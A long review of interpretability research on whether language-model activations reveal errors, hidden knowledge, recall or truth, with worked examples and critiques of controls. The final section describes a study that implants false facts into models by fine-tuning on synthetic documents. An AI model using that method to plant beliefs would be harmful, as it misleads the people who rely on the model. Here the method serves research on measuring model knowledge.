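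Even a perfect method might not do much better there. Meditron answered 26% of the MedQA questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give, so nearly all of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Before the model has answered, a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Llama-3.1-8B answered 71% correctly, and its probe reached 0.79 within MedQA, so that model does have a signal beyond which benchmark a question came from.

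Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to reduce errors on held-out questions by steering the neurons with the highest CETT scores. Steering these neurons moved the output by 0.012 on their scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant advantage over the controls, and stronger steering didn't make answers more accurate. Some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test data, too few to detect a modest effect. The steering also changed only one layer, and the rest of the model may be able to compensate if the information is spread over many layers.

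### Choosing a fair control

Anyone who claims that a set of neurons is special should compare it with random sets that have the same number of neurons from each layer. Layers differ in how well they predict errors, and in the models that Derogar Odolou and colleagues studied, the lower ones contributed little. If the chosen neurons come from the upper half of the model and the control neurons come from all of it, the chosen set may predict errors better only because of the layers it came from. A comparison with neurons drawn at random from the whole model instead tests whether the selection was worth doing at all.

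A single random set isn't enough for comparison, because it could do unusually well or poorly by chance. With 250 random sets, a researcher can report how many outperform the chosen set. A set with no special advantage would have only about a 1 in 251 chance of outperforming all 250. Repeating the comparison with sets of several sizes shows whether the advantage lasts beyond the first few dozen neurons.

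Interventions need closer matching because neurons chosen for a high CETT contribute more to their layer's output than typical neurons do, so switching them off disturbs the model more. The random neurons should come from the same layers and cause a change of similar size when switched off. The researcher also has to compare the chosen set with the random sets directly, because finding that only one of them differs significantly from the unmodified model doesn't show that they differ from each other.

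## Comparing what the activations hold with what the model says

A detector can predict that an answer is wrong without showing whether the model has stored the right one. A model that names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital may never have learned that the capital is Dodoma, or it may have learned this and failed to produce it. *Inside-Out* tests for hidden knowledge, meaning right answers that a researcher can identify better from a model's activations than from its outputs.

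### Counting correctly ranked pairs

For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced it. A second language model marked every answer right or wrong.

They then scored each candidate in several ways. Three external scores use only the model's output probabilities:

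- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- P(True), the probability that the model replies "correct" when it sees the question with the candidate and has to judge it

The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations after it has read the question and the candidate.

For each question and scoring method,

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

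K* is 1 if K equals 1, and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording to save computation.

Here is a made-up example with two right and three wrong candidates for Tanzania's capital:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dodoma | Yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
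| Arusha | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Dodoma City | Yes | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Mwanza | No | 0.005 | 0.05 |

There are six pairs. By probability, "Dodoma" ranks above "Arusha" and "Mwanza", and "Dodoma City" ranks above only "Mwanza", so K is 3/6, or 0.5, and K* is 0. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its K and K* are both 1.

K is like an AUROC calculated within a single question. A signal for familiar names can't raise it, because all the candidate answers are to the same question about the same name.

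### Results for three models

The test covered about 1,700 questions per model, on four relations whose answers are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its K was 40% higher on average than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, so the 40% average implies about 49% for Mistral 7B. These gaps are relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.57 would count as 14%.

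P(True) was the best external score in every case, and it explains why Llama's gap is so small. Llama's probe had a much larger advantage over the other two external scores. Llama can therefore identify many right answers that it is unlikely to generate, and a researcher who looked only at generation probabilities would have reported far more hidden knowledge.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On about one in six of those questions (9% of all questions), the probe ranked the reference answer, which the model had never generated, above every wrong candidate. Chance can't explain this, because by the published counts the spouse questions had more than 200 wrong candidates each on average, so random scores would put the reference answer first less than 1% of the time.

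One such question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. It never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". K was 0.375 for probability, 0.625 for P(True) and 1 for the probe. But the probe barely separated "Volvo" (0.080) from "BMW Group" (0.065). Both right answers also repeat a word from the question, so a preference for repeated words would have ranked them first too.

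The researchers also measured accuracy when they picked one answer per question:

| Model | Greedy answer | Most probable sample | Probe's top sample | Probe's top choice, reference answer added | At least one right sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.8% | 20.0% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 49.8% |

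Gemma has the largest gap in K but gained the least accuracy from the probe, one percentage point over greedy decoding. K rises when a probe moves a right answer from the bottom of the list to the middle, which doesn't help anyone who needs a single answer. A 57% gap in K therefore doesn't mean Gemma could answer 57% more questions.

### Does the probe bring knowledge of its own?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might supply knowledge that the model lacks. The researchers trained their probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that also appeared in the test. For questions about spouses, they made sure that a training question about one partner couldn't reveal the answer to a test question about the other. The probe therefore can't have learned the tested facts from its labels. Training on 1,000 questions instead of 2,000 made little difference.

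If the probe's right and wrong examples had come from different questions, it might have learned to detect whether the model can answer a question correctly instead of which answer is right. The researchers therefore used only questions the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one the model had generated for the same question.

The examples still differ in how the answers were produced. The right answers were greedy answers that matched the reference, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which can produce odd text. The probe may therefore have learned to score tidy, database-style names higher, which would favour the reference answer in the cases where the model never generated it. This could be checked by adding reference answers from other questions to the candidates and seeing whether the probe ranks those highly too.

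A probe can also combine clues. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on activations, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. But a region's income is partly predictable from other things the model has learned about it, so a probe can estimate the income well even if the model hasn't stored the figure. In the same way, a probe could favour a spouse from the right country and century, which would still be a guess, though based on information from the model.

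### A badly calibrated readout

A model's replies can also be much worse than its output scores at distinguishing right from wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe tested on logical structures it hadn't seen in training reached an AUROC of 0.964. The model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" reached 0.887 without any training, so the probe's lead over the output scores was much smaller than its lead over the replies.

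The model ranked the conclusions well, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Suppose this difference is 5 and 4 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. All four are above zero, so the model answers "YES" to all of them, but a cutoff of 3.5 would make every answer right. Villuri and colleagues fitted one such cutoff on some structures and applied it to others:

| Model | Accuracy of replies | AUROC, output scores | AUROC, probe | Accuracy with fitted cutoff |
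|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by moving its scores towards zero. The 8B model's problem was that 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. That fits the *Inside-Out* results for Llama fairly well, but not those for Gemma. The probe still did better than P(True), even though P(True) is itself an output score and a misplaced cutoff doesn't affect K, which compares answers to the same question. The objection is stronger against studies that compare a probe with a model's yes-or-no replies. Villuri and colleagues' evidence also comes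 from synthetic tasks (logic puzzles and mazes), which don't involve recalling facts.

The same study gives a reason to check simpler explanations first. When the 4B model wrote its own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. Two other studies found that activations add little to predictions of correctness. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an output-based detector raised its AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama on multiple-choice questions. The gain was at most 0.004 on a task where the outputs alone were nearly sufficient. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of 2.4 percentage points over prompt features, which is within the noise. These studies predict whether a model's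 own answer is right instead of ranking candidate answers to one question, so they don't contradict *Inside-Out*.

### Wrong answers when the right one can be decoded

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at the moment just before a model produces the first token of its answer. They gave eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models 500 questions each from PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity. They examined the cases where another word scored higher than the right answer's first token.

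In these failures, they tried to decode the right token from the middle layers. They called it readable if it scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation. Dodoma, for example, would have to beat capitals such as Nairobi and Lusaka. The results depend on the decoding method:

| Method | Failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own output layer, applied to middle layers | 23–42% |
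| The same, with a fitted correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| A trained probe | 27–31% |
| The same kind of probe, trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| Readable by all three real methods | 10–16% |

With eight competitors, chance would make one answer in nine readable, or 11%, which is close to the result for random labels. The trained probe exceeds that control by 14 to 21 percentage points. But the competitors may not include the answer the model chose. For example, Dodoma could score higher than Nairobi and Lusaka but lower than Dar es Salaam in every layer. A readable answer is therefore evidence of some link between the subject and the right object, but it doesn't show that the model ever favoured the right object over its mistake.

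Ruscio and Thompson next changed the final residual stream so that the right token had as much support as in a typical successful answer. This made the right token win in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. But the edit requires knowing the right answer, and a similar edit could promote a wrong one. Among failures in which the right token was behind by a similar amount, those with readable answers also recovered less often in all eight models. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about what the model stores.

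After the edit to correct the first token, the full answer was right for only 31% to 38% of the questions the model had failed. Some of these successes may involve little recall, since a one-token answer is complete once the edit gets the first token right.

Their experiment with prompt formats is better evidence. For each model, they found 18 to 45 cases in which it answered a question correctly in one format and failed in another. They copied the residual stream from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied from a different question. In these cases, the model could produce the answer and the format determined whether it did. (These are the corrected figures. An earlier version of the paper applied the model's final normalisation twice,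 which distorted several results.)

### Facts stored but not recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested for storage without using activations, so they could study closed models. They gave a model a passage from Wikipedia, usually about 100 words long, that stopped just before the answer. The model had to continue the passage or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They then applied the stricter test described earlier, which asks about the fact in both directions without the passage.

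The benchmark tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. As Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts it hadn't stored fell from 85% to 23%. The share it had stored but couldn't recall directly rose as high as 40%.

The difference between what a model stores and what it recalls is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of those stored facts. For the most-visited fifth, it had stored 99.5% and directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts.

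The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall because a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. If a model passed each task and question independently 90% of the time, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as known. Real results aren't independent, and a gap remains when each direction is considered separately. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. The passage might also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from their passages, but testing with articles published after a model's training would check this directly.

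Models can recover many of these facts by thinking, meaning that they write intermediate text before answering. Models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This difference supports the passage test, since its labels predict which facts thinking can recover. Even with thinking, the strongest models failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

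Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2%, up from 20.6% with no reasoning. The content of the reasoning also helps. When the researchers extracted related facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the benefit. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, trained models to write down linking facts before answering. Direct questions failed to elicit more than half of those facts, as judged by a language model.

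Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*. They argue that the facts a model doesn't know are missing from it, not merely hard to extract. They tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, and counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the model's sampled answers were right. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Thinking raised the share of known facts in Gemma-4-12B only from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

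Aijaz and colleagues give two reasons to think the unknown facts are missing rather than inaccessible, neither of them strong. First, for 91% to 98% of the unknown facts, none of eight sampled answers was right. But if the right answer had a 1% chance of appearing in each sample, all eight would miss it about 92% of the time, and *Inside-Out* found answers that seem to be stored yet never appeared in 1,000 samples. Second, a probe could separate known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. But a probe that detects that recall is about to fail would give this result whether the fact was missing or inaccessible. Aijaz and colleagues concede that the distinction may not matter in practice.

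Their conclusion may still be right for their facts. Models are less likely to have learned obscure details about Arab culture than the better-known Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, and the open models are smaller than the frontier ones. Giving the same open models the passages that contain the Arabic facts, cut off just before the answer, would help test this.

Another approach is to check the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in that data, including passages about names that occur only once. For these names, they report that a probe scored 84% and the models' answers scored 54%, with a smaller gap in larger models.

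However, the two figures have different baselines. On events after training, where the models could only guess or infer, probes scored 51% to 64% and the models' answers scored 33% to 44%. Some of the 30-point gap therefore comes from the probe's easier task. A model also may not have stored a fact that appeared in its training data, although the fact's presence there rules out the simplest reason for not knowing it.

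### What can be inferred from a wrong answer

A model that answers incorrectly may still store the fact but fail to produce it from that prompt with that much computation. If the answer is hard to guess and the model reliably gives it in another format, after thinking, or in the middle of the original passage, the fact is probably stored. A probe that ranks the right answer first is weaker evidence, because the ranking could also come from clues in the wording or inferences from related facts.

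Showing that a model lacks a fact is harder than showing that it has one. Repeated failure to elicit the answer makes it more likely that the fact is absent, but researchers can be nearly certain only when the model had no chance to learn it, as with an unpredictable event after its training ended. For other facts, they can report only which methods failed to elicit the answer.

Many wrong answers can involve stored facts, which makes a neuron that tracks storage less able to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of stored facts and 20% of facts that aren't stored, whether or not the model recalls them. If every correct answer comes from a stored fact, the neuron is active on 80% of correct answers. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failures of recall. If 70% of a model's errors involve stored facts, the neuron would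 be active on 62% of wrong answers, and its separation score, the difference between the two rates, would be only 18 points. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, where at least 85% of the unknown facts aren't stored, the same neuron would score at least 51 points.

A researcher could therefore conclude that the neuron matters only in small models, when it responds to storage equally well in large ones. Sorting the wrong answers with the passage test first would avoid this mistake. It would also let the researcher compare stored facts that the model recalls with stored facts that it doesn't, which is the better way to look for neurons involved in recall itself.

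## Checking whether a difference shows truth, recall or familiarity

A neuron or probe that separates correct from incorrect answers may respond to the truth of the answer, to the recall of a stored link, or to the familiarity of the subject. On most benchmarks these go together, because models get famous subjects right by recalling true facts about them. They come apart in only some kinds of answer:

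| Case | Example | Truth signal | Recall signal | Familiarity signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled and right | Dodoma as Tanzania's capital | On | On | On |
| Right by luck | Portland, for an obscure person who happens to come from there | On | Off | Usually off |
| Associated error | Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace | Off | On | On |
| Unassociated error | Portland, for an obscure person born elsewhere | Off | Off | Usually off |

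A recall signal here is present whenever the answer comes from a stored link to the subject, even if that link is the wrong one for the question. The familiarity column includes the word "usually" because a name can be very familiar to a model that still has to guess the fact.

A researcher can separate truth from recall by comparing recalled facts with associated errors. In both groups, the model draws on a stored link to a familiar subject, so only a truth signal should differ. Comparing recalled facts with unassociated errors about equally familiar subjects can separate recall from familiarity. Comparing all right answers with all wrong ones doesn't make either distinction.

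Lucky guesses are a useful control. A model's activations are the same for blind guesses that turn out right and those that turn out wrong, although a truth signal would in principle be on for the first and off for the second. If a probe separates the two, it must be using some clue in the names or questions, or else the model wasn't guessing. A truth signal can therefore cover only facts the model has learned something about.

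### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

Cheang and colleagues compared correct answers with both kinds of error on 12,293 questions. Each question asked for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person in Wikidata. They took greedy answers from LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, marked them, and sorted the wrong ones in three steps:

1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
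2. Block attention to the subject's name and record the probabilities again.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved. If they moved further than they do for the average correct answer, call the error associated, and otherwise unassociated.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the movement. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and highest when no token has a nonzero probability in both. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

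An ordinary comparison of right and wrong answers is a poor test of truth because only 16% of the errors in these counts are associated. Suppose the model recalls every correct answer. A detector that is on for everything the model recalls, including the associated errors, and off for everything else would have an AUROC of (1 + 1 − 0.16)/2, or 0.92, without using any information about truth.

Cheang and colleagues therefore tested the two kinds of error separately. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, tested it on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

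| Information used | Unassociated errors against correct answers | Associated errors against correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Residual stream at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

For Mistral, the probe at the last token scored 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something rather than whether the answer is true.

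They found a similar pattern when they trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it had made an unassociated error. It declined questions where it had made an associated error at almost the same rate as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

The subject's popularity explains much of this. In the least-visited third of the popularity scale, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-visited third, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Correct answers and associated errors both become more common as page views rise, so page views can't separate them.

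Page views alone, without any activations, separate unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, and the best probe scores only 0.06 higher. The high scores in the first column could therefore come largely from familiarity. Repeating the test on only the most-visited subjects, where about a third of the answers are unassociated errors, would show how much of the separation remains.

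### How much of the result comes from the sorting

The sorting uses the model's dependence on the subject, so the finding that the groups differ in this dependence is partly circular. It's possible to estimate how much of the difference is due to the sorting.

By definition, every associated error lies above the threshold and every unassociated error lies below it. Correct answers lie on both sides, because the threshold is their average. Suppose half of them lie above it, and that on each side they have the same distribution as the errors there. A detector that measured only the shift in probabilities would then have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for either kind of error, because it would tend to rank associated errors above correct answers and unassociated errors below them.

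The sorting creates about the same amount of separation for both kinds of error, so it doesn't explain why one score is 0.93 and the other 0.69. But it does weaken the case for any truth signal in the second column. A score of 0.69 is well above chance, and neither fame nor the answer's probability explains it, but a probe could score higher than that just by detecting that associated errors depend unusually strongly on the subject. The probe might also use which of the four relations a question is about, if the model makes associated errors more often about spouses than about birth dates, for example.

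Cheang and colleagues accept that their labels guarantee a strong effect from blocking attention, but reply that two other interventions support the same conclusion. Corrupting the subject's vectors, or the vector at the last token, also changes the output much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors.

The evidence from the subject's vectors isn't very independent of the sorting, because those vectors can influence the answer only through attention, which the sorting blocks. Corrupting the last token's vector is a better check, but confidence may affect the result. A confident prediction can lose more probability than an uncertain one, and the model is about as confident in its associated errors as in its correct answers. The sorting may partly select confident errors, which would also help explain why the answer's probability doesn't identify them.

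A cleaner approach would define associated errors without using the model's internals, for example by counting how often the subject and the wrong object occur together in the training text. The researcher could also apply the threshold to the correct answers, which Cheang and colleagues keep as a single group. Correct answers that barely depend on the subject are probably lucky guesses. There should be few of them here, because a full date of birth is hard to guess, but they could matter a lot for relations whose answers are easier to guess.

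### The layer at which an answer appears

If a model recalls its wrong answers in the same way as its right ones, both should appear at about the same layer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, converted the vector at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, and recorded the layer at which the model's eventual answer first ranked top. For correct one-token answers, this was on average about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each. For the first token of a longer correct answer, it was about layer 25 in both models. Later tokens ranked top at earlier layers. In Pythia, the three tokens of a three-token answer first did so at about layers 27, 20 and 12.

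Wrong answers are harder to analyse because it isn't clear where they end, or whether they state a fact at all. After "The capital of USA is", a model might write "New York" or "the best city in the world". Gupta and colleagues used a language model to select the replies that named a wrong fact and mark the words that expressed it. In these replies, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. The researchers suggest that recalling something other than the true answer takes less effort.

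A difference in activations between correct and incorrect answers is weak evidence of a different mechanism. The answers concern different facts, and the incorrect ones may start with more common words. Common tokens tend to become top predictions earlier. In Pythia's first layer, the ten most frequent tokens account for more than 75% of the top predictions. The incorrect answers also include both associated errors and default guesses. Separating these would make the test more useful, because associated errors should appear at about the same depth as recalled facts, while default guesses might appear earlier.

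### Predicting errors from another model's activations

A probe may predict errors only because some questions are hard for every model. In that case, a different model's activations should predict those errors equally well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave all three models the same questions, recorded activations at the end of each question, and trained probes to predict whether one of the models would answer correctly.

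On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its errors little or no better than another model's activations did. Gemma was the only model whose own activations did better on factual questions, and its activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors.

Pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal of Llama's success also predicts Gemma's. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets.

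The advantage is small. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own activations raised the AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.034, which was 6.8% of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. These figures imply that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. By the same calculation, Llama's own activations scored about 0.50, which is chance level. On the full set of TriviaQA questions, Gemma's own probe scored about 0.75, so most of what an ordinary probe detects is not specific to the model.

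Testing only on questions where one model is right and the other is wrong also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Gemma is wrong on every such question that Llama gets right, so if Llama's activations indicate that Llama will be right, they push the probe towards the wrong prediction about Gemma. An advantage for the model's own activations still shows that at least one of the models has a signal specific to itself, but the size of the advantage doesn't measure the strength of that signal.

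On mathematics questions, by contrast, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage at any depth. A plausible reason is that the difficulty of a sum is visible in the problem, while which facts a model has memorised depends on its training. On factual questions, the advantage first appeared at about layers 10 to 15, which fits the account of recall.

The probes are applied to the question before the model has produced an answer, so they cannot be detecting truth in the strict sense. They could be detecting recall or familiarity. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes remained substantially successful on factual tasks, which suggests that familiarity contributes a lot.

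*Grounding Probes* (2026) detects one model's hallucinations from the activations of a separate observer model that reads the text. It doesn't compare the observer's activations with those of the model that wrote the text, so it doesn't show how much the observer misses.

### The case for a truth signal

The best evidence for a truth signal comes from statements that researchers give the model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models represent the truth of a statement along a direction in their activations, and that probes for this direction trained on one topic also work on others.

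*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording could explain this transfer by training classifiers on short runs of words instead of activations. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording classifier scored 49% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes for models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters both scored 97%. Familiar names can't explain the transfer either, since the training statements were about numbers.

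The same check revealed a weakness when the training set contained only "larger than" statements and the test set only "smaller than" ones. The wording classifier got every statement wrong, because the word order that makes one kind of statement true makes the other false. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe scored 7% and the 70-billion-parameter model's scored 55%. The smaller model's probe had apparently learned something close to the wording.

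In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a similar reversal that depends on the layer. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to zero, so the probes ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers, the probes ranked the statements correctly.

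A probe may detect only that a word is unexpected. Such a probe would label "Paris is not in Australia" as false because "Australia" is unlikely after "Paris", and the early-layer probes make this mistake. The middle layers must contain something that also depends on "not".

Poulis and colleagues also trained a probe on one-step sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and tested it on their simple statements about cities. At layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96. Sums don't have famous or obscure subjects, so familiarity can't explain why the probe also worked on the cities.

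There is also a plausible reason for such a signal to develop. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) point out that true statements may tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it registers whether the text so far is true. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones. If larger models develop the same way, their truth signal depends on stored facts and can't help with facts they never learned.

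The signal is narrower than truth in general. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, its AUROC was only 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The direction also changed when they put "Is the following correct?" before the statement. For simple statements about cities, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the original. A direction found on statements without such a question may therefore be wrong for cases where the model has to judge an answer.

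Evidence from models' own answers is similar. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better than existing methods by reading activations at the exact answer tokens. But their classifiers transferred only between tasks that require similar skills. The researchers take this as evidence against a universal truth feature.

High scores within a single benchmark do little to show whether a probe detects truth, recall or familiarity. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for a linear probe on four benchmarks, and at most 0.541 for methods based on repeated sampling. If each question comes with both a right and a wrong answer, sampling cannot distinguish them, because the variation in the model's own answers is the same whichever answer the researcher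 supplies.

Aiersilan also found that attention in the first block separates right from wrong answers on the HaluEval-QA benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. At that point the model has hardly begun to process the text, let alone recall a fact. The right and wrong answers probably differ in something simpler, such as their length or how many words they share with a passage in the prompt. A probe in the middle layers could use the same difference.

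### Changing the wording

A difference in activations that reflects truth should remain when a statement's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Haller and colleagues altered the statements in four benchmarks by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, or translating them into French or Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels to match. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score doesn't just mean that an old probe failed to transfer. They tested ten models and used perplexity to measure how unusual the altered text was.

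Llama 3.1 8B's activations separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The separation weakened as typos, punctuation and odd word order made the text less predictable. The same happened, to different degrees, on all four benchmarks and in all the model families. Haller and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on how closely a statement resembles the training text.

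Llama's ignorance of the answers doesn't seem to explain why the separation weakens. When only the MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly were used, the separation was better to begin with but weakened at a similar rate, with a standardised slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 for the full set. The slopes are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Some are steeper than −1, including −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which isn't possible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor.

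Translation and negation don't fit the general pattern. Translation barely raised perplexity but reduced the separation more than its perplexity would predict. Negation affected neither perplexity nor the separation for the non-linear probe, which again suggests that the activations contain more than a match between familiar words.

The results with typos also fit the explanation that the separation depends on recall. A model given "Tanzxnia" may fail to retrieve anything about Tanzania, so it would have nothing to compare with "Dodoma". This could happen even if the model answered the original question correctly. A better test would keep only the altered questions that the model still answers correctly. If the separation disappeared on those questions too, the signal would be more sensitive to wording than the model's knowledge is.

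### Training a model to accept false facts

When a model's error comes from ordinary training, a researcher can rarely be sure what the model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training false facts into models. Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, a language model wrote documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

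They also tried stating the false fact persuasively in the prompt and editing the weights directly. The edited models often failed to apply the fact in related tasks. The prompted models applied it but often abandoned it when challenged. The models trained on documents usually kept to it, even when debating another model, except for some of the most absurd claims.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on activations from 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied it to pairs of statements, one expressing the implanted fact and the other the real one, and counted the pairs in which the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false. This happened often for both the document-trained and the prompted models, again except for the most absurd claims.

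If the probe tracked truth in the world, its output would not have reversed. A probe that separates true from false general knowledge very well can therefore be tracking agreement with what the model has learned. The reversal may not require training, since a persuasive prompt had much the same effect on the probe. The probe's output also didn't predict which models would stop asserting the false fact when challenged.

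For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could succeed by detecting traces of the extra training.

The probe identified most of the implanted false facts. It missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. The researchers found no general linear signal that distinguished these facts from true ones.

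The facts that the probe did catch don't necessarily show that it detects truth. Slocum and colleagues examined this kind of probe with a sparse autoencoder and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Another possible explanation is that the most absurd claims conflict with much else the model has learned. For instance, an inverse cube law contradicts a great deal of physics, while a claim about a golfer's decision contradicts very little.

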